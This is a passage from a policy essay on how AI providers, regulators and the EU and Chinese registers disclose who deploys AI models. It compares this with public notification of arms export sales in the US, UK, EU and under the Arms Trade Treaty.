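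IBM said that its contract terms were "confidential and proprietary" and that government customers would have to consent before it shared their details. This is a more direct reason for withholding names than any Google gave. A provider could still publish such details if it asked its customers and they consented.

The four enterprise-focused companies in Wan and colleagues' index averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because a firm that builds a model into its product also takes on the model's risks. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, but the high scores of other such companies are evidence against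 that as a general claim.

But those customers want to know about the model. Before signing a contract, a bank may ask a provider about training data and safety tests. It may have little need to know which other banks have signed one, and may prefer to keep its own name private. IBM and Writer disclosed a great deal but still withheld customer names. Their scores show that enterprise suppliers can be transparent, but not whether they could publish a customer list without losing business.

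### Totals without names

Anthropic earned three of the five points for usage data, more than most companies, and Wan and colleagues call it a leader on the subject. It has released findings from one million consumer conversations, and its Economic Index analyses the economic tasks people use Claude for. The September 2025 edition covered uneven adoption across places and among enterprises.

Studies like these depend on sorting requests into categories. Wan and colleagues gave companies a sample quarterly dataset that divides queries into 20 broad job-related categories and contains no personal information. A provider that applied this method to requests from the welfare agency's claim-sorting tool would assign each request to a category such as "office administration", discard the account name and the text of the claim, and publish the category's share of all requests.

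Discarding the text protects the claimant, whose application may describe an illness or a debt. Discarding the account name, which hides the software firm, has a different justification because an organisation does not have the same privacy interest as a person applying for housing support. A provider could protect every claimant and still publish which organisations account for most of the usage in a category, if it had a reason to and its contracts allowed it.

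Categories also describe a task better than its consequences. "Office administration" could cover both a tool that sorts letters by date and one that decides whose payments to delay. A study cannot cover traffic that the provider never receives, such as requests from Anthropic's Bedrock customers or the military's use of Claude on classified networks.

OpenAI earned its only point for usage data for its policy on keeping and deleting data. It earned none for the amount of usage, the categories of use or the countries where people use the model. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about how its models affect mental health after release. It did so in an addendum about sensitive conversations to the GPT-5 system card, the document that describes how it tested the model. Such data can be valuable to people who confide in a chatbot, but they do not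 identify a clinic or an insurer that has built the model into its own service.

Consumer totals are easier to find. PYMNTS's *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users* repeats Google's figures that 63 per cent of people who use the Gemini app talk to it aloud and that Gemini generates more than 150 million images a day. Such figures show how popular a product is with the public, but not how many hospitals or ministries run the same models inside their own systems.

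### Rules, enforcement and banned accounts

All 13 companies publish rules on who may use their models and for what, but they disclose less about how they enforce those rules. Only Anthropic earned points on all five usage policy indicators, including one for publishing enforcement statistics. Meta earned two points, which must be the ones every company earned for stating permitted users and uses.

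OpenAI became less open about enforcement between the last two editions. In 2024 it could point to its GPT-4 system card, which described how reviewers and automated classifiers looked for violations and how the company might warn, suspend or ban a user who kept breaking the rules. In 2025 the o3 system card included much less about enforcement; for instance, it said the model can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may violate OpenAI's policies. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes automated systems and human reviewers who watch for misuse after release, but the passage refers to its consumer products.

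Enforcement statistics and reports on banned accounts cover customers who have lost access. They show what kinds of abuse a provider looks for and sometimes how it detected a case. They show very little about the remaining customers, and readers need that information to check whether the provider enforces its usage policy evenly. A large number of bans could result from strict enforcement or from widespread abuse.

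A provider cannot ban customers for violations it cannot detect, so a ban report with no military or police customers in it could mean that none broke the rules or that the provider had no way of knowing.

### Customer stories

When providers are advertising, they do publish who deploys their models, for what purpose and with what results. IBM listed no customers under the indicators for enterprise and government customers, but it named two users under an indicator that gives credit for assessing the model's benefits. It reported that the US Open tennis tournament produced 220 per cent more match reports with Granite, and that the company Blue Pearl cut its data processing and analysis time by 65 per cent with a job-matching engine built on the model. Writer also referred readers to a page of customer examples, and reported that a research agent built on its model had cut the time needed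 to compare five software products by about 90 per cent.

Both companies earned the benefits point. The impact group has no matching indicator for harm to affected persons, and customer stories are unlikely to report such harm. IBM's sentence on Blue Pearl gives the time saved, but not how well the engine matched job seekers or whom it passed over. The welfare agency might gladly appear in a story about shorter queues, but that story would leave out the woman who waited eleven weeks.

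IBM explained that its marketing staff approach clients separately for public case studies, so a case study appears only if the provider wants to publish it and the customer agrees. These case studies don't show what a typical deployment looks like, let alone a controversial one.

Customer stories weaken the confidentiality objection, because they show that some customers will let a supplier publish both their name and what they use the model for. A provider could ask every new customer for this permission at sign-up, just as Anthropic already asks for a description of intended use, and publish the details of those who agree. Customers with something to hide would presumably refuse, so a voluntary list would be least complete for the deployments that outsiders most need to check.

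## Registers required by law in the European Union and China

Customers can refuse to be named on a voluntary list, so a complete list needs a law that compels registration. The European Union and China each have such a law, though neither requires the company that trained a model to publish its customers' names. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems and the public bodies that use them, but the database will not name the models behind those systems. China's internet regulator already publishes lists of generative AI services and the apps built on them. The Chinese rules connect apps to models but mostly leave out deployers.

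### Who has to register in the EU

An annex to the AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits. Article 49, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a company to register itself and its high-risk system before bringing the system to market. A public authority must also register before using the system, by selecting the company's entry in the database and adding its own use. Anyone acting on the authority's behalf has the same duty, so the authority can't avoid registration by paying a contractor to run the system.

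The Act calls the first party the "provider", meaning whoever puts the system on the market under its own name. In the welfare example, the provider is the software firm, an integrator. The firm would register the claim-sorting tool, and the agency would register its use of the tool. The AI company whose model reads the claims would register nothing, because it supplies a general-purpose model that the firm turned into a benefits tool. The cloud marketplace would not appear in the register either.

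This works better than a provider's customer list in one respect: it covers deployments that no supplier can see, because the duty to register depends on the use. If the agency's technicians downloaded an open-weight model and built the tool themselves, the model's developer would know nothing about it, but the agency would still have to register, both as the maker of a high-risk system and as its user.

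Under Article 26, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the supplier. This gives integrators that hope to sell to governments a commercial reason to register.

Private deployers have no such duty. *Recital 131* of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows them to register voluntarily, so a bank that scores loan applicants with a registered system will appear in the database only if it chooses to. The bank must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but Article 49 does not require it to put even a summary of that assessment in the database. Readers will be able to see, for example, that a hiring tool is on sale in Germany, but not which supermarket chain uses it to reject applicants. Most employers, lenders and insurers are private, so most deployers in those fields will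 probably not appear.

Treating public bodies differently has some justification, because the claimant cannot take her housing application to a rival welfare agency, whereas a borrower can try another bank. But that argument is weaker if several banks use the same scoring system, and the borrower could not learn from the database whether they do.

### What an entry contains

Under Annex VIII of the Act, the software firm would have to supply its name and contact details, the tool's trade name and its intended purpose. It would also have to describe briefly what data the tool uses and how it works, state whether the tool is still on the market, and list the EU countries where it is available. The other main fields are a declaration that the tool complies with the Act and instructions for use.

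The agency's entry would be shorter. It would give the agency's name and contact details, the name of the person submitting the information, a link to the firm's entry, and summaries of the agency's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, its data protection assessment. It has no separate field for the purpose, so readers would have to rely on the firm's description and the summaries. The full rights assessment has to describe the agency's process, how often it will use the tool and which groups the tool is likely to affect, but a summary of two vague sentences would tell the claimant very little about these.

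Even so, the claimant could search for her agency, find the tool, and read which software firm designed it and for what purpose. This is close to what a deployer register would disclose, which is who uses a system and for what.

A claimant would probably not learn which model reads her claim, because Annex VIII has no field for it. If researchers found that a model misreads claims written in a regional dialect, they could not search the database for public bodies whose tools use that model. Adding a field for the model to the integrator's entry would solve both problems, and the integrator could always fill it in because it knows which model it bought.

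The Act requires a supplier to register its deployers' names and contact details in only one situation, when it tests a high-risk system with them in real-world conditions. Under *Article 71*, only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise product safety can read those entries, unless the supplier agrees to publish them. EU legislators evidently thought that a supplier could compile such a list, at least for a trial.

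### The closed section

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure, non-public section of the database. Only the Commission and designated national authorities can read that section, and each national authority sees only its own country's part.

The closed section of the EU's register holds less information than the public one, although in principle a confidential register can hold more, because rivals and criminals are not meant to see it. An integrator selling to the police leaves out the description of the system's data and logic, the details of any certificate and the instructions for use. A police force leaves out the summaries of its impact assessments. The remaining information is mainly who supplies the system, who uses it and what it is for. Supervisors can demand further documents under other powers, but they must first know what to ask for.

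The security objection justifies some of this secrecy. A smuggler who knew how a border agency's system picks out vehicles could try to avoid being flagged. It is harder to see why the public should not be told that a police force uses facial recognition at all, especially when government departments elsewhere publish inventories of their AI. Someone wrongly identified by such a system could not use the database to find out which product made the mistake.

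Two other groups of systems are missing from the public database. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers. Systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act. If an EU country's army had used Claude in an operation like the one in Caracas, the Act would not have required an entry even in the database's closed section.

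### Systems that a company judges not to be high-risk

A company may decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system's use is on the high-risk list. It can do this if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or polishes work that a person has already finished. Under the 2024 text, the company still had to register the system.

The European Commission proposed abolishing that registration as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become an enforcement loophole. Legislators kept the duty to register but reduced the information companies must enter, which Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes as a reversal of earlier drafts. The preamble to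 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

The final text nevertheless deletes two of the nine fields: a short summary of why the company considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of EU countries where the system is available. The company must still state which legal exemption it relies on. It must also document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. National authorities can ask for this document, but the public can't see it.

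If the software firm argued that its tool is exempt because it only prepares claims for officials to decide, the argument would probably fail. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that treats a recent change of address as a warning sign very likely profiles them. But a lawyer for the claimants who read the register entry would learn only which exemption the firm had chosen, not the firm's reasons or whether anyone in her country used the tool.

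The agency would also be missing from the register, because public authorities have to register only their use of high-risk systems. Once the firm has classified its tool as not high-risk, the agency has nothing to register. An integrator's private legal judgement can therefore keep its customers out of the public record. The deleted summary would have helped outsiders challenge that judgement.

### When the public will be able to search it

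The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* confirms.

It is less clear whether the Omnibus also postponed registration. It delays the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in the fifth (European Commission, *Article 49*). Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says in *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement* that the duty applies from 2 December 2027.

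The wording better supports the earlier date, but the later one is more practical. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in a postponed section, so a company cannot yet be certain that it has anything to register. According to Henning, the Commission will not set up the database until the second half of 2027, so the company also has nowhere to register yet.

Older systems may take even longer to appear in the database. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A welfare agency that bought a claims-sorting tool in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore use it without appearing in the database until then. A bank's scoring system has no such deadline, so it could remain exempt for as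 long as its design doesn't change significantly.

### What companies and deployers must tell each other

The Act also requires information to be shared privately along the supply chain. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. They must also prepare technical documentation that regulators can request, including the usage policy and the methods of distribution. Article 53 requires them to publish only a summary of the content used to train the model. A regulator could thus learn that a provider sells through a cloud marketplace without learning who buys there. Most open-weight models under free licences are exempt from the documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough for the EU to class them as a systemic risk.

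Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus explicitly includes suppliers of AI models and lets authorities fine companies that break this rule. Most of the information goes from the supplier to the maker, but a model provider that signs such an agreement will learn that its model is going into a high-risk product. In the welfare example, the provider would learn about the software firm but not the agency. If the cloud company signed as supplier instead, the provider might not learn about either.

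Article 25 also covers customers who use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. If the welfare agency bought an ordinary office assistant and used it to judge claims, the agency would take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's maker. The company that sold the assistant would then have to supply documentation, explain known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

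That exception makes sense for a company that means what it specifies. But the company does not have to check whether customers comply, so the exception treats a company that never checks the same as one that enforces its rule. A disclosure duty limited to what a provider already knows has the same weakness, because a provider that never checks has less to disclose.

Information moves up the supply chain mainly when something goes wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents. If a system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, the deployer must also stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. In the welfare example, these reports would go to the software firm, which the Act treats as the system's provider. The company that trained the model might learn of the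 fault only if the software firm passed on the report.

Under Article 26, a deployer must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This notice would be more useful to the claimant than the database, because she would not have to search for it. Employers must also inform workers before using such a system at the workplace. The notice does not have to name the model, however, and journalists and researchers who are not affected will not receive one.

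None of the three articles requires a model provider to publish the names of its customers. Article 25 expressly protects confidential business information and trade secrets when suppliers share documentation, so the EU has accepted the confidentiality objection for most information that companies share with each other. It has overridden that objection where a public authority uses a high-risk system. The authority's entry links to the software firm's, which reveals a business relationship that both might have preferred to keep private.

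### China's two lists

China's lists are older and are based on products. Interim measures of 2023 require companies to file generative AI services offered to the public with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if the services have "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) translates the criterion. A chatbot that can discuss the news with millions of people clearly qualifies. The company carries out a security assessment and submits it through the regulator's local office. If the filing succeeds, the service receives a filing number.

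If an app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its operator registers the app with the local cyberspace authority instead of repeating the full national filing. In its notices, the regulator also tells operators to display the underlying model's name and filing number, either prominently in the app or on its product page.

Both lists are growing quickly. By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps or functions, according to the official figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of the services and about three-quarters of the apps were added that year. The regulator announced another 48 services and 46 apps for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records 72 and 49 more for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 apps by the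 end of April.

In a hypothetical case, a software firm in Chengdu offers the public an app that answers questions about housing subsidies, using a model filed by a Beijing company. The national list gives the Beijing company's name and location, the model's name, the filing number and the date. The Chengdu firm's registration gives the corresponding details for the app. A tenant can find the model's name and filing number on the app's product page and look up the number to learn which company filed the model. The EU database has no field for the company that supplied the model.

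The display rule is especially useful for tracing faults. If researchers discovered that the Beijing model gave wrong advice about eviction, they could look for its filing number on other apps' pages and warn the operators, although they would have to collect those pages one at a time. Hundreds of operators now have to reveal which supplier they use, which Western companies often treat as confidential. Their compliance shows that an integrator can supply the information with little administrative work. It does not prove that the disclosure does them no harm, since they have no choice.

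The lists contain much less information about who uses the products. The measures cover services offered to the public, so a housing office in Chengdu that used the same model internally to sort applications would not need to file anything. A deployer appears on the lists only if it runs a public-facing service itself, as a bank might by offering customers a chatbot under its own name.

Figures from Beijing suggest how much China's filing lists leave out. In January 2026 the city had more than 200 filed models and 147 registered applications, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). The city's leading AI companies had served over 30,000 institutions, according to the same announcement. The announcement gives only this total, and the filing lists do not identify most of those institutions.

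| Party or fact | EU database | Chinese lists and notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the model | Absent, unless it also sells a high-risk system | Named, if it offers a filed service |
| Integrator | Named, with the system's purpose | Named, if it runs a registered app |
| Model behind a product | No field for it | Shown by the app's operator |
| Public body using the system | Named for high-risk uses, except in the closed section | Named only if it runs a public-facing service |
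| Private company using the system | Named only if it volunteers | Named only if it runs a public-facing service |

### Registration and content control

China also uses its filing system for censorship. The interim measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the security assessment includes tests of a model's output on politically sensitive subjects. A service therefore receives a filing number only after satisfying the state about its political content and more ordinary matters, such as its handling of personal data.

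The same regulator polices AI products after their release. In the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. There were about ten times as many of these products as entries on the two lists in April. This suggests that many AI products reach the Chinese public without an entry, though the total doesn't show how many should have had one.

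A register's usefulness to the public depends partly on what else its keeper does with it. In China, the filing number lets a tenant trace a bad answer to its source, but it also lets officials find the company responsible for an answer they dislike. The EU database poses less of this risk because registration does not require approval of a system's political content. Still, any government that knows which organisations use which model can pressure them, so a confidential register needs limits on what officials may do with it.

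### Registers of models, and US law

Two proposals would create registers chiefly for governments. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023) that developers should register large models so that officials know which ones exist. The register in the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, would be largely confidential, so developers could give officials technical details and safety results that they would not want rivals to read.

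Confidentiality is a sensible choice for that purpose. A government register might obtain some of the information that Anthropic keeps from the public on competitive grounds. But officials could not use a list of models and developers to find out which welfare agencies to warn about a faulty model. The EU plans to publish a list of general-purpose models that it considers a systemic risk, and that list will not identify the agencies using them either. To trace a fault from a model to the people it harmed, officials would have to connect a register of models to a register of deployments, for example through the missing field in the EU database.

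US rules require less disclosure of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but not its customers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, mainly covers safety plans and incident reports. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to publish the types of high-risk system they supply or use, and deployers to notify people affected by important decisions. Legislators postponed it in 2025 before those duties applied. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so it cannot require a provider to name its customers.

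## Arms exports: what licensing makes public about buyers and uses

US law requires AI developers to disclose almost nothing about their customers. For large weapons sales abroad, it has required the government to notify Congress since the 1970s, and the public can read many of the notices. Arms exporters generally need official permission to sell, so officials know the seller, the buyer and the intended use before the goods leave the country. Governments therefore already have this information, but they differ widely in how much of it they publish.

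### One sale from application to report

Suppose an American manufacturer agrees to sell 6,000 night-vision sights to the border police of a South American country for $60 million. It applies to the State Department for an export licence. Licences mainly cover equipment, while services and broader transfers of technical data go through separate agreements (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The application describes the sights, gives their number and value, and names the end user (the final recipient, here the border police) and the end use (what the recipient plans to do with them, here night patrols). So far only the two parties, the department and two congressional committees know about the sale. The committees receive applications for large commercial sales as soon as the department receives them.

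Licensing officials may also ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer confirms that it is the final recipient, states the end use and promises not to pass the goods on without permission. The certificate goes to the seller and the licensing officials, and the public doesn't normally see it. The border police could sign it and still use the sights against demonstrators, so governments sometimes send officials to check after delivery.

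The committees review a large sale confidentially before the department formally notifies Congress. The review lasts 20 to 40 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), and any member can object by placing a "hold". The department generally waits until the member's concerns are settled, though it doesn't have to. After notifying Congress, it must wait another 30 days before issuing the licence.

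The public learns of the sale from the notification. The law requires the State Department to publish such notifications in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the department published 49 of them together in February (State Department, 2026). If the border police had ordered 600 sights for $6 million, the sale would have been too small to require a notification, and none would have been published.

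### A notice about missiles for Greece

Many large sales go from government to government, under section 36(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. The *Security Assistance Management Manual E-Change 483*, from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that administers these sales, requires officials to send Congress a numbered certification before they offer the buyer a contract. This applies to major defence equipment worth at least $14 million, defence goods or services worth at least $50 million, and construction worth at least $200 million. For NATO members and five other allies, including Japan and Israel, the thresholds are $25 million, $100 million and $300 million, and Congress gets 15 days' notice instead of 30.

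On 16 July 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a sale to Greece worth an estimated $80.1 million. The Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript of Congress, printed the notice six days later. The total was below the $100 million threshold for a notice, but the $32.1 million of major equipment was enough to require one.

The notice names the Greek government as buyer and AeroVironment, of Simi Valley, California, as principal contractor. Greece wants 350 Switchblade 300 missiles, which circle over an area until their operator picks a target, and 35 control systems. It will pay partly with US military aid. The package also includes the larger Switchblade 600, an anti-tank missile, but the notice does not give the number.

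It describes the purpose only in general terms: the sale will help Greece "deter current and future threats", support coalition operations and work more easily with US forces. It does not specify which units will get the missiles or where they will be stationed. Readers can still infer a good deal about their use from the weapons themselves, because a technical annex describes the smaller missile as "optimized for anti-personnel missions".

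The annex also describes the missiles' encryption and says the larger model can fly for over an hour. It warns that an advanced adversary who learned the specific hardware and software could develop countermeasures. The department evidently judged that it could name the buyer and outline the weapon as long as it withheld the engineering details. Some notices also have a classified annex, which any senator can read in a committee office. This combines named disclosure to the public with a confidential register for legislators.

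AeroVironment's rivals can also learn from the notice that Greece wants to buy such weapons. The US government's $32.1 million estimate covers 350 missiles and their control systems, so rivals can work out that it expects each missile to cost at most about $92,000. For these sales, Congress has decided that oversight matters more than keeping that information from competitors.

The main gap is sales too small to require notice. On 25 November the State Department approved $621.9 million of maintenance support for Ukraine's F-16 fighters, with Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway paying. The package adds to an earlier sale that fell below the notice threshold, according to Xinhua's *U.S. approves sale of 621.9 mln USD F-16 maintenance equipment* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in July 2025 would widen the gap by raising the equipment threshold for NATO countries from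 $25 million to $105 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*. The Greek sale would not have required notice with the higher threshold.

The president can also declare an emergency and skip the waiting period that gives Congress time to debate a sale, as the administration did in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait. The administration still had to notify Congress of the sales and justify the emergency.

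### British, European and treaty reports

Britain publishes less about individual sales, but its figures include small ones. Its Export Control Joint Unit issues quarterly statistics on licences that officials granted, refused or revoked. It published the figures for January to March 2026 on 27 August, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The UK government's *Strategic export controls* sorts the decisions by country and type of licence, but the tables do not identify the exporter or the police force, army or company that will receive the goods.

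The UK government's *Israel export control licensing data* (2026) claims that no other export control regime offers "this level and frequency of transparency". Quarterly publication is frequent, but the American notice about Greece is more detailed, since it names a contractor and gives an exact number of missiles.

Britain's figures have also become harder to use. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) gets its data from the government's searchable database, which covers only licences from the older of two application systems. CAAT's *UK arms exports in 2024* (2026) points out that the newer system's licences appear only in bulk totals, so outsiders can't pick out individual ones. Moving applications to new software was enough to reduce what the public can see, without a minister needing to decide on more secrecy. The government is developing a replacement database.

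Open licences, which let an exporter make repeated shipments without applying each time, are another gap. A committee of the UK Parliament has asked what officials are doing to improve data on the equipment, quantities and companies involved.

The EU's main publication on arms exports is an annual report. The Council of the EU's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026), published on 22 April 2026, gives the number and value of licences for 2024. It also covers refusals and actual exports, according to Theatrum Belli's *Contrôle des exportations de matériels et de technologies militaires* (2026). A public online database that starts in 2013 holds the same kind of data, and the EEAS's *EU Annual Reports on Arms Exports* describes it as a means of ensuring "utmost transparency". These figures would often come too late for someone who wanted to question a sale before delivery.

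The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, requires its member states to report their exports and imports of conventional arms each year. Under Article 13, they may report either authorised or actual transfers and leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information". A typical entry gives the other country, the type of weapon, and the number or value.

| Source | Seller | Buyer | Quantity | Purpose |
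| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US section 36(b) notice | Principal contractor | Government | Exact for major equipment, sometimes missing for the rest | In general terms |
| UK quarterly statistics | Not named | Destination country only | Number of licences; poor data on open licences | No breakdown by purpose |
| EU report and database | Exporting country only | Destination country only | Number and value of licences | No breakdown by purpose |
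| Arms Trade Treaty report | Exporting country only | Importing country | Number or value, unless withheld | No standard entry |

Only the American notice names a company, and none of the four sources shows what the buyer later did with the weapons.

### Treaty reports that the public cannot read

Member states had filed 70 of the 115 treaty reports due for 2025 by 27 August 2026, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat. About 30 per cent of the filed reports are private, so only the secretariat and other member states can read them. The public can therefore read about 49 reports, 43 per cent of those due. That share will probably rise because many states file late. Member states have now filed 78 of the 113 reports due for 2024, and 31 per cent of those filed are private.

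In the first year, 2015, states filed 87 per cent of the reports due and kept only four private. But states can meet a duty to report while disclosing less over time. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that seven of the states that report publicly always combine their figures on small arms, and that 17 more have switched from detailed to combined figures at least once.

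Governments withhold some export details for security reasons. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that 15 of the 50 states that had published reports for 2024 by October 2025 indicated that they had withheld sensitive information. The Netherlands did not disclose how many F-16s it sent to Ukraine, and Belgium did not disclose how many Sidewinder missiles it sent. But both governments named the weapon and the recipient, even though Ukraine was at war.

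Other private reports are harder to justify. At least 42 states have filed a private report, and 19 of them sent a public report to a separate UN arms register for the same year, according to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025). States that explained their choice to researchers mentioned security, sensitive information and obligations under other agreements. Some had filed privately by mistake. According to Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting and use of information*, states also worry about political sensitivity and administrative work, and see limited value in reports that few people use.

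### Two American confidentiality rules

By default, the United States discloses some information about export licences for weapons but withholds it for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Section 38(e) of the Arms Export Control Act, which governs commercial licences for military goods, keeps the destination countries and the types and quantities of goods public unless the president finds that disclosure would be contrary to the national interest. This rule does not cover the rest of the application.

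Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps dual-use licence applications and related records secret unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. A likely reason for treating these records differently from those on arms exports is that the buyers are often private companies, whose orders may reveal what they plan to make.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025), the U.S. Congress was concerned about a lack of transparency over licences for restricted organisations in China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Congress's *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) therefore requires the Commerce Department to report to two congressional committees every year. The first report was due by 19 August 2026, if funds were available.

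For each application, the department must give the applicant's name, a short description of the item, the end user's name and location, an estimated value, the date and the decision. It must also report the results of its checks on end users. The required details don't include the end use, so even the committees may have to infer it from the item and the recipient.

The law lets the public see only aggregate statistics. The secrecy rule in section 1761(h) covers everything else, and the department must leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation. The law applies only to recipients that are in an embargoed country and on one of two Commerce Department lists of restricted organisations. Those lists are already public, so the secrecy mainly protects American companies that apply to sell to the listed organisations. Companies may still feel some pressure. In *New legislation expected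 to increase congressional oversight of US export controls*, McGahn expected the law to change how they make decisions about sensitive technology and perhaps to draw attention to deals with controversial buyers.

The EU also publishes totals for dual-use goods. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) puts China's share of the exports at 25 per cent and the number of transactions that member states refused on security grounds at 487. Readers can see that officials refuse some sales, but cannot check whether they refused the right ones.

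A US licensing scheme for AI models would probably resemble the dual-use system more than the arms system, because a bank can draft letters with the same model that an army uses to sort intelligence. If the scheme followed the current dual-use rules, the public would see only totals, and legislators at most would see the names.

### Whether notification changed any sales

Congress has never blocked an arms sale through a resolution of disapproval under the Arms Export Control Act, but it has changed some sales in other ways. In 1986 President Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia missiles, including shoulder-fired Stingers. Both chambers voted by large majorities to stop the sale. Reagan vetoed their resolution but dropped the Stingers, and the Senate upheld his veto by a single vote. In 2016 legislators objected to using American aid to help Pakistan buy F-16s. The State Department told Pakistan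 to use its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan did not accept in time.

In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against parts of the package, and the president vetoed all three. Legislators knew what the administration was selling, but they did not have the votes to override the vetoes.

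The Congressional Research Service also thinks that objections during confidential consultations may have dissuaded presidents from formally proposing some sales. If legislators can stop a sale before the public hears about it, a confidential register may achieve much of what publication is supposed to achieve, but only if its readers have some power over the sale and are willing to use it.

There is less evidence about the effect of public pressure. After a public outcry over an arms deal with Saudi Arabia, Canada's foreign ministry assessed the risks and concluded in 2019 that there was "no credible evidence" linking Canadian exports to Saudi violations, according to PBI-Canada's *Human rights defenders and the Global Affairs Canada 2025 annual report* (2026). Amnesty International and the research group Project Ploughshares published a 50-page rebuttal two years later. The outcry forced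 the government to give reasons that outsiders could examine, though those reasons supported the exports. In Britain, parliamentary and public interest led the government to publish more figures on licences for Israel.

### How far the comparison reaches

Publishing information about arms sales takes relatively little work because officials have already collected it to license them. No government licenses each sale of access to an AI model. The nearest equivalents to the application and the end-user certificate are the sign-up forms some customers fill in, which nobody has to verify, and the know-your-customer checks that a cloud company might make. A government that wanted to publish similar notices about AI would first have to require someone to report the sales.

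Governments do the publishing, and neither section 36(b) nor the treaty requires a manufacturer to post its customer list. Arms exports are therefore a better precedent for a public register that providers and integrators report to than for a rule that each provider publish what it knows.

Arms buyers are relatively few and mostly states. AI providers have far more customers, most of them private, so notifying Congress about each one would be absurd. The comparison with arms buyers is much closer for ministries, armies and police forces. Each of the Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 could reach four times the ordinary threshold for notifying Congress about exports of defence goods and services. Export law would not have required a notice about these contracts, which were domestic purchases, or about the use of Claude in Venezuela.

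A threshold based on price would also miss many of the AI deployments that matter most to the people affected. A regional welfare agency's claim-sorting tool might cost less than a few of the missiles Greece is buying. Price is a poor measure of risk for arms too, so the law requires notification of commercial sales of certain firearms from $1 million. For AI, it would make more sense to set the threshold by use, as the EU does with its list of high-risk systems.

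Officials can count missiles, though this is harder than it looks. According to CAAT's *UK arms exports in 2024 addendum* (2026), new survey data lowered the reported value of British arms export contracts for 2022 and 2023 by 15 and 18 per cent, partly because the earlier figures had counted some contracts twice. AI use has no obvious unit, and counting accounts or the volume of text reveals little about how many people are affected or what happens to them. This matters less to the claimant, who needs to know what the system is used for rather than how much it is used.

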